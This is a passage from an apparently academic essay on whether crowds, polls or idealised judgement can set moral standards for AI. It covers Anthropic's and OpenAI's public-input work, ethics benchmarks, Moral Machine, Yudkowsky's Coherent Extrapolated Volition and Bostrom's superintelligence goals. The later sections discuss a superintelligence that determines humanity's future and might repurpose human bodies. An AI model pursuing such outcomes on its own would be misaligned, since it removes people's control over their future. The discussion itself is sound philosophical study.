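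Less stereotyping is a good standard, and most people would probably accept it. But the result means that this crowd did better than this company by a standard both sets of researchers already held. It is also a single comparison, between one list written by a group of Americans and one written by the company. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, which plausibly explains the lower bias, but a careful employee could easily have added the same emphasis. To learn whether crowds tend to write better constitutions, researchers would need to compare many crowds with many small teams and test for more than stereotyping.

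Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The much longer constitution it published in January 2026 was again mainly the work of its own staff.

### Checking the rulebook against the public

OpenAI had already written its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, when it compared the Spec with public views. In August 2025, it published the results of this work, which it calls collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to questions on which people's values differ. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec and looked at where the two rankings diverged.

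People mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed the wording in some places, put off other changes and declined some. The measure is again agreement, though this time the company's document had to match the public's views. High agreement is reassuring to a company that wants its rules to be acceptable, but it can't show that the rules are right. When OpenAI declines a change that the public favours, it must have a reason other than public opinion.

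In 2026, OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset in which people rank answers and also write down what makes an answer good or bad. These criteria are easier to argue with than a bare ranking because a reader can see why people chose as they did. But testing how well the criteria predict people's rankings still measures fidelity to the crowd, as Delphi's 92.8% does.

People can also choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied more than the answers of 21 language models did. If all four answers a person ranks take the same position, her ranking can't show that she wanted a different one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore generated deliberately varied answers and measured whether this helps a model learn what different people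 prefer. Their method measures people's preferences more accurately but doesn't settle what to do with them.

### Can anyone benchmark being ethical?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no test could measure how ethical a machine is. A benchmark needs a set of questions and a way to score the answers, and scoring them as ethical or unethical requires correct answers to compare them with. If the builder uses survey data such as Moral Machine's for this, the data stand in for moral facts, as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) also observed. No amount of data about what people say they want a car to do can establish what it ought to do.

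Dilemmas make particularly bad test questions. Philosophers designed the trolley problem, for example, to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so it isn't supposed to have an agreed answer to score responses against.

LaCroix and Luccioni then consider whether there are moral facts. Some philosophers think that moral claims express attitudes and so can't be true or false. Others think that they are all false. If either group is right, there are no moral facts for a benchmark to match. A builder who says that her machine is 78% ethical has therefore taken a side in a dispute that philosophers haven't settled, usually without noticing. A computer can learn to recognise unicorns although none exist, but LaCroix and Luccioni answer that it can match drawings of unicorns, which do exist. A moral benchmark could likewise match social conventions, but it would then be measuring conventions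 rather than moral facts.

They add that even if there were moral facts, tests would still miss endless rare situations, and a mistake in one of them may kill somebody.

These arguments don't justify the word "impossible". If there are moral facts, someone might write a test that happens to match them, though she couldn't show this to people who reject her answers. The point about rare situations is a reason not to trust any test too much, and it applies equally to brake tests, which engineers still run. It does follow that a builder shouldn't call a test score "ethicality". LaCroix and Luccioni suggest talking about values instead, because readers will then ask whose values they are. A builder can still say "Our model relies less on stereotypes, as BBQ measures them", but shouldn't say "Our model is more ethical" without defending the standard.

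They also have a practical worry. Suppose the ethical choice for a car is to swerve and kill its own passenger. Customers may prefer a car that always protects them, so the manufacturer has a reason to favour a benchmark that rates such a car highly and then advertise the score.

### Where the choices go

Baum and Slavkovik argue that consulting a crowd doesn't relieve a designer of weighing one moral consideration against another. They accept that collecting people's views is sometimes helpful, but say that it only moves the moral choices elsewhere.

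They use the example of a program that must decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Somebody has to decide which features matter, how to combine them, which options are permissible and which of those to pick. Removing the photograph protects children's dignity but suppresses history. Keeping it preserves history and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect children's dignity. If the program counts points in favour, removal gets one and keeping gets two. If it requires two points, only keeping is permissible. If any objection counts as a veto, neither option is permissible.

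A designer who finds this uncomfortable might ask the public. She can ask at any of these stages, and the choice matters. Suppose, for example, that three people agree the photograph should stay only if it is historically important and showing the child is acceptable.

| | Historically important? | Acceptable to show the child? | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
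| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The photograph stays if the designer polls them on the two considerations and applies their shared rule, but it is removed if she polls them on the verdict. Nobody has been inconsistent, and the three people's answers are the same in both cases. Her choice of question decided the outcome, though she may not have realised it.

This supports the claim that social aggregation meets difficulties similar to those it was meant to avoid, but it doesn't show that they are equally large. A designer who chooses which question to ask, especially before seeing any answers, has less control over most cases than one who judges every photograph herself. Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state their assumptions and keep them open to challenge, but they don't recommend giving up on public input.

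### Public views as advice

Members of the Moral Machine team have defended their project in a way that avoids most of these objections. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they say that nobody should translate the website's results directly into policy or code them into cars, because its visitors were self-selected, its scenarios were simplified, and many people are prejudiced. They say policymakers can use the data to learn what the public thinks.

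"The Moral Machine Experiment" compares the public's answers with ethical guidelines for automated vehicles drawn up by a German commission of experts. Both would sacrifice animals to save people. But the public largely approved of sparing children at the expense of the elderly, while the commission rejected any discrimination by age. The commission doesn't have to change its rule, but it now knows that the rule will surprise people and that it should explain why it chose it.

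This defence doesn't depend on the crowd being right, so it isn't circular. It also has a strength that its authors don't emphasize. An engineer who uses the welfare key would treat what people say about their own street as a fact to include in the calculation.

The defence is harder to maintain when the Moral Machine team suggests using public opinion as a tiebreaker. The German commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but also forbade offsetting one victim against another. The team thinks public preferences might help when expert guidance conflicts like this. But the public would then be making the decision, so the team would have to rely on either the procedural justification or the wise-crowd one, and the wise-crowd one needs a standard. The project's history is also in some tension with the defence, since LaCroix and Luccioni point out that several of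 the Moral Machine researchers also worked on the voting system, which was designed to make the car's decisions.

The table sets out what each builder or research team measured and where the standard came from.

| System | Source of the views | Measure | Origin of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine voting system | 1.3 million website visitors | Match with a vote among models of those visitors | The visitors, as modelled |
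| Delphi | Mainly educated, white US crowdworkers | Match with labels kept out of training | The crowdworkers |
| Habermas Machine | Small groups of people in Britain | Preference over a human mediator's statement, outside ratings, agreement within groups | Participants and other members of the public |
| Moral graph | 500 Americans | Whether participants felt represented and found the result fair | The participants |
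| GPT-4o as moral adviser | Training text and human ratings | Ratings against a newspaper ethicist's advice | About 900 Americans |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Stereotyping on BBQ, among other tests | Researchers who wrote the tests, and people who rated answers |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Match between their rankings and the Model Spec's | Participants, with OpenAI deciding which disagreements to act on |

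## Idealised judgement and mutual correction

The people whose answers went into Delphi and the Moral Machine system gave the opinions they held at the time, some of which were probably hurried or misinformed. A designer could instead ask what these people would think under better conditions, for example if they knew more and had longer to consider the question. This standard would still come from the crowd rather than the designer, but it could show that the crowd's present opinions are mistaken. The designer could also start with a rough standard and a rough poll and use each to correct the other, much as scientists built good thermometers before anyone had one to copy.

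### Ideal observers

The philosopher Roderick Firth gave a well-known account of better conditions in 1952. Very roughly, he proposed that an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, vividly imagines how the act affects everyone, and has no personal stake in it. The observer's knowledge excludes moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer had to know what is wrong to qualify as ideal. By this definition, a whole town can be wrong to ignore the village downwind, because someone with no stake would presumably take the villagers into account.

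In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use a more cautious version, in which the disapproval of informed, rational and impartial observers is only evidence that an act is wrong.

If an ideal observer's disapproval makes an act wrong, the observer can't be mistaken, and anyone who describes the observer differently gets a different morality. If the disapproval is only evidence that the act is wrong, we still need a reason to think that informed and impartial people judge better, and checking their track record requires already knowing some of the right answers.

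### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something similar as the goal for an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is box A but Fred's volition is box B, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

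Besides filling in missing facts, the machine would work out what people would want if they thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but tells himself it is because Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A machine that could model Fred's mind might predict that he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, and so leave the killing out of his extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky included growing up "together" because people change their minds partly by talking to each other, and he expected other people's company to make them nicer.

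The machine would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, which Yudkowsky calls coherence. This isn't a majority vote, because a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused preference of 60%. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand, the machine shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should shut down safely instead of guessing.

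Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules before he finished the essay, because a rule that requires broad agreement is itself hard to remove. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary he helped edit, recommends the goal only to builders who are extremely confident they can give an AI complicated aims.

He gives programmers no larger vote than anyone else, partly out of fairness and partly out of fear of error. He thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He tested his position by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers were building the machine and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. It would be useless for him to tell them to adopt his values, or for them to tell him to follow the Qur'an. Each side could instead advise the other to distrust its present self, work out what it would think if it knew more,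 and include the whole world. People would then also have less reason to fight over who does the programming.

This is a good argument against programmers writing their own values into a machine, but it relies on a commitment to treating people alike that Yudkowsky held before any extrapolation. Under Rawls's condition that people must actually carry out a fair procedure, a prediction of their wishes also lacks the fairness of a vote.

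The programmers also have to choose the first definition of what people "would want" because, as Yudkowsky writes, "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." Humanity's extrapolated wishes may then replace that definition, but he allows that different starting definitions could lead to different final ones, each the best by its own criterion. Each of the five voting rules likewise elected itself, which gave the residents no way to choose between them. Yudkowsky isn't troubled that the result could depend on the starting definition, as long as people end up with a nice place to live, which is itself a loose standard.

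One correspondent asked Yudkowsky whether the wishes of a few unusually wise people might be a better goal. He replied that the machine would first need a definition of wisdom, and that programmers who supplied one would be taking over the world by proxy. "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier," he writes. But you can ask what you would count as wise if you knew more, and then ask that wiser self to improve the definition. Because the first step doesn't use a definition of wisdom, this avoids the simple circularity of defining "better" as "approved by the crowd". It doesn't guarantee that the later steps lead anywhere good, and Yudkowsky says he isn't sure they do.

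### The Last Judge

In one of Yudkowsky's cases, only 20% of people care about kindness even after extrapolation. The other 80% approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power create innocent minds and torture them. They lose nothing under this rule. He calls outcomes like this a real possibility but refuses to rule them out in the design, because a designer who adjusts the method until the answer looks right might as well abandon the method.

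Yudkowsky's safeguard is a person he calls the Last Judge. The programmers would choose this person for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome before the machine acts and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try about three methods in all. Picking one outcome out of three would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. He wasn't certain a judge would be necessary, and he thought setting one up safely would be difficult.

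A judge who saw the torture rule would presumably reject it, but to do so she would need a standard that 80% of extrapolated humanity doesn't share. If she uses her own present convictions, she is applying a predetermined ethical view, though only as a veto.

Yudkowsky recognises that such a veto could block a better future. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects any good future to contain things that would horrify people now. The judge therefore has to decide whether her horror reflects a real failure or only her own prejudice, and she can't settle that just by being broad-minded.

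Some people fear what humanity would choose because they think other people are rotten. He asks what they are comparing those people with, and argues that any better ideal they have in mind came from a human brain, so the machine would already include it. He is right about where the ideal came from, but that doesn't help the 20%, whose ideal is included in the calculation but does not prevail. A standard can come from a person and still be independent of the combined result.

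Yudkowsky says the combined result would have no moral authority, and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a separate and bolder theory, in which asking what is right just means asking where our present way of making decisions would lead if we knew more. If "our" also includes the 80%, this theory would make it hard for the judge to justify her veto.

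### Aiming at moral truth

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers leaving the crowd out. The designers would tell the machine to do what is morally right, and it would take the meaning of those words from its understanding of ordinary language. The idea, as Haggstrom (2014) explains, is that a superintelligence might succeed at a task where humans have failed. If the machine couldn't find moral truths of the required kind, it would fall back on extrapolated volition or shut itself down.

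Under this goal, 80% of humanity can't authorise torture if torture is wrong. But the right action might be terrible for people. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, the machine might use the matter in human bodies to build something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom therefore also discusses moral permissibility as a goal. The machine would do what humanity's extrapolated wishes favour, but only among morally permissible actions. This leaves more room for what people want, unless morality permits only the best action.

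Neither goal defines the right answer by anyone's vote, so the definition is no longer circular. Checking the machine is still a problem. Suppose its output is that cars should never exceed 20 kilometres an hour. This may be a truth that everybody missed, or the result of a mistake the engineers made in building the machine. People could compare the machine's other conclusions with their firmest convictions, but they would learn nothing from a machine whose conclusions always matched those convictions.

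### Choosing how to idealise

Baum objects that somebody has to decide how to improve people's views. Yudkowsky wants people to develop together, but Baum points out that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that many of the best moral philosophers worked largely alone. A designer also has to decide how long the reflection lasts and what to do with any contradictions that remain.

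Suppose 42 of 100 residents want slow cars today. After reading accurate figures on accidents and pollution, 56 would want them. Another month of thinking alone would lower the number to 47, while a month of meetings would raise it to 61. The designer can therefore determine whether slow cars get a majority by choosing when to stop the process and whether residents may talk to each other.

A theorist can try to remove disagreement by imagining people who are rational, self-interested and ignorant of who they will turn out to be. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, explains how the original dispute then returns. Such people might choose cars that minimise harm and give passengers no special protection, but critics can doubt that they would, or ask why their choice matters if most real people want cars that favour passengers. Robinson treats the search for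 hypothetical agreement as a useful first step that usually leaves some disagreement for another method to handle.

Baum also doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that it is bad to harm people by bringing them into existence, but not good to benefit people by doing so. On this view, having children can be bad but never good, and humanity should die out after the present generation. Benatar presumably didn't want this before he started thinking about it, so Baum concludes that careful thought made Benatar's view worse.

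Baum's conclusion also needs a standard, and he takes it from common sense, which holds that humanity should continue. A follower of Benatar would answer that common sense needs correcting. Yudkowsky's scheme has some protection against a lone philosopher, because one person's conclusion wouldn't cohere with everyone else's wishes. But if enough reflection would lead most people to agree with Benatar, the designer would have to decide whether to trust their later views or their earlier ones. Baum is right that this is a contentious ethical decision, though his example doesn't show which views the designer should trust.

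### Mistakes that people already admit

A defender of idealised judgement can reply that people disagree much less about good conditions for judging than about moral conclusions. Hardly anyone on either side of the dispute about driving speeds would prefer to judge with false pollution figures. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that people criticise each other for judging out of ignorance, confusion or bias, so correcting for these helps people apply their own standards rather than imposing someone else's.

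Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use the allocation of donated kidneys as their test case. A surgeon told them about a call at 3 a.m., when a donor had died in a car crash and he had a few minutes to choose which patient would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. The researchers want to give such a surgeon a program that predicts what he would say if he were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. He would still decide, but if its prediction differed from his choice, he would have a reason to think again.

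To build it, they first ask people which features of a patient should and shouldn't count. They clean up the answers, add features that philosophers have proposed, and check the list with new participants. People then choose between pairs of patients whose features conflict, or flip a coin if they see no significant difference. A learning program uses these choices to model each person's judgements. In preliminary surveys, almost everyone said that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and the vast majority said that race, gender, religion and wealth shouldn't. People were more divided over criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

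The corrections are the last step, and so far they are mostly plans. Researchers could measure the effect of ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information. They could look for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features to see whether people give a feature much more weight in the longer descriptions. They could hide a patient's race to reduce bias. Since postcodes can stand in for race, they could then check whether Black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of getting a kidney.

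Suppose 60% of participants rank a heavy drinker lower, but only 35% do so after learning that drinking didn't cause his illness. For about a quarter of the participants, the low ranking depended on a factual mistake, and they would probably say so themselves. Researchers can check a correction like this by informing people and asking them again, but they can't use that method to check what humanity would want after centuries of growth.

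Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who held that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They cite a 1976 study as confirming this. Someone who supports executions because she thinks they deter murder may change her mind when she sees the evidence, but someone who thinks murderers deserve to die can learn every fact and keep her view.

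Bias is harder than false information to correct without taking sides. Counting a criminal record against a patient looks like prejudice to someone who thinks every life has an equal claim, and like a relevant consideration to someone who thinks conduct matters. A survey can find the features most people agree to ignore, but the majority then decides what counts as a bias. The nine residents who gave the neighbouring villagers no weight might all accept that judgements should be impartial and still think a town may put its own people first. The defender's reply is therefore strong for true information but much weaker for impartiality, because deciding what is impartial can mean deciding the moral question in dispute.

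### How thermometers got better

Chemists seemed unable to check a thermometer without already knowing a temperature, yet thermometers became very accurate. Hasok Chang describes how this happened in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and Williams uses Chang's history as a model for judging democracies.

Starting from their sensations of hot and cold, people noticed that fluids expanded when things felt hotter. They built thermoscopes, which show that one thing is hotter than another without giving a number. They could then use the instrument to correct the sensations that had guided them in building it. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives the same reading anywhere in the bowl.

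Scientists next used the boiling point of water as a fixed point for a numerical scale. They later found that it varied more than they had thought, so they switched to the temperature of the steam above the water, which was steadier, and built more accurate thermometers.

They could also compare instruments with each other. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while thermometers containing air at different densities agreed closely. This gave him a reason to prefer air thermometers even though he didn't know the true temperatures.

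Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists never had an instrument or a temperature that they knew to be exactly right. They relied on what they had, used it to find its own faults, and judged their progress by how consistent their readings and instruments were with one another.

Williams suggests evaluating democracies in a similar way, with expert research on both what goes into an election and what comes out of it. Suppose people believe that the last election was reliable and that the country's latest war was justified. Researchers then find that earlier reports on the war left out important facts, and people come to see it as a disaster, which gives them a reason to re-examine the election. If new research finds that voters were well informed after all, people may have to reconsider the war. They continue until their judgements about the process and its results fit together.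 Rawls called a similar state in ethics reflective equilibrium, which people reach by revising general principles and particular judgements against each other.

### Two rounds with the car

The engineer can try this method. She starts with the standard that the best speed is the one with the greatest total benefit, and with an online poll of drivers as her procedure.

In the first round, the poll favours driving fast past a school by 70 votes to 30. Her standard favours driving slowly, because a few saved seconds don't make up for the danger to children. She checks the poll and finds that it told people how much time they would save but gave no accident figures, and that it left out everyone who lives on the road. She uses the standard to correct the procedure by fixing both problems, and the new poll favours driving slowly by 80 to 20.

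In the second round, she asks about the road past the asthmatic resident's house. The improved poll favours slow cars by 75 to 25, but her standard favours fast ones, since two thousand commuters would each save a minute. Many respondents write that nobody should become seriously ill so that other people can get home a minute earlier. She agrees, and realises that she would never let a car run over a pedestrian, however many minutes it saved. She therefore limits her standard so that small gains to many people can't outweigh a serious harm to one. This time the poll has led her to correct the standard, and the two now give the same answer for both roads.

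She has done more than use the poll to confirm itself, because the poll and her standard each failed a different test, and she can explain both resulting changes to people who disagree with her.

But in the second round, a second engineer might decide that respondents felt sorry for one resident they could picture, and rewrite the question to mention only a small number of asthma attacks per year. If the poll then favours fast cars, his standard and procedure agree as well as hers do. The engineers disagree about whether sympathy for the resident is an insight or a bias, and each had to settle that before deciding what to revise.

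### When the parts fit but the answer is wrong

The standard and the poll can also share a mistake. If the engineer's total covers only the town, and only townspeople answer the poll, the two may agree perfectly about sending traffic past the downwind village. More rounds of correction won't help, because neither includes the villagers.

Thermometry had some protection against this. Water boiled at unexpected temperatures and glass thermometers gave different readings, whatever scientists hoped to see. Facts can surprise people about policies too, for example when exhaust that everyone thought harmless makes enough people sick to fill a hospital. But if the patients are villagers, their illness will change the policy only if the people setting it already think villagers matter.

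The starting points differ as well. Nearly everyone agrees that fire feels hotter than snow, and people could build on that agreement. Some moral judgements are about as widely shared, such as that a car shouldn't run down a child to save its passengers a minute. People agree much less about how many commuters' minutes are worth one asthma attack, and those who begin with different answers may revise their views carefully for years without coming to agree.

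Williams's version also depends on public trust. Citizens who hear that their elections are unreliable may vote less carefully, which makes the elections worse, whereas mercury expands in the same way whatever people think of thermometers. Researchers therefore have to convince the public as well as each other, which Williams thinks will be hard. People may suspect that the subject is too complicated to measure, however hard the experts try, or that career incentives and outside interests have influenced the findings. The experts also have to judge whether a war was just, and a citizen who rejects their values has little reason to accept that part of their work. Williams prefers this approach to the alternatives, but leaves open whether it is attractive overall.

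Mutual correction widens the circle, and the wider circle is nearly harmless only on some questions. Regnault could have some confidence in air thermometers because instruments that differed in a relevant way gave the same reading. People can have similar confidence in a moral judgement, such as the judgement that slavery is wrong, when others have reached it from very different principles and in different circumstances, though they may all share a bias. For the road past the asthmatic resident's house, the two engineers started with the same standard and poll, revised both carefully, and reached different speeds. The consistency of either engineer's views does not show that the other is mistaken.
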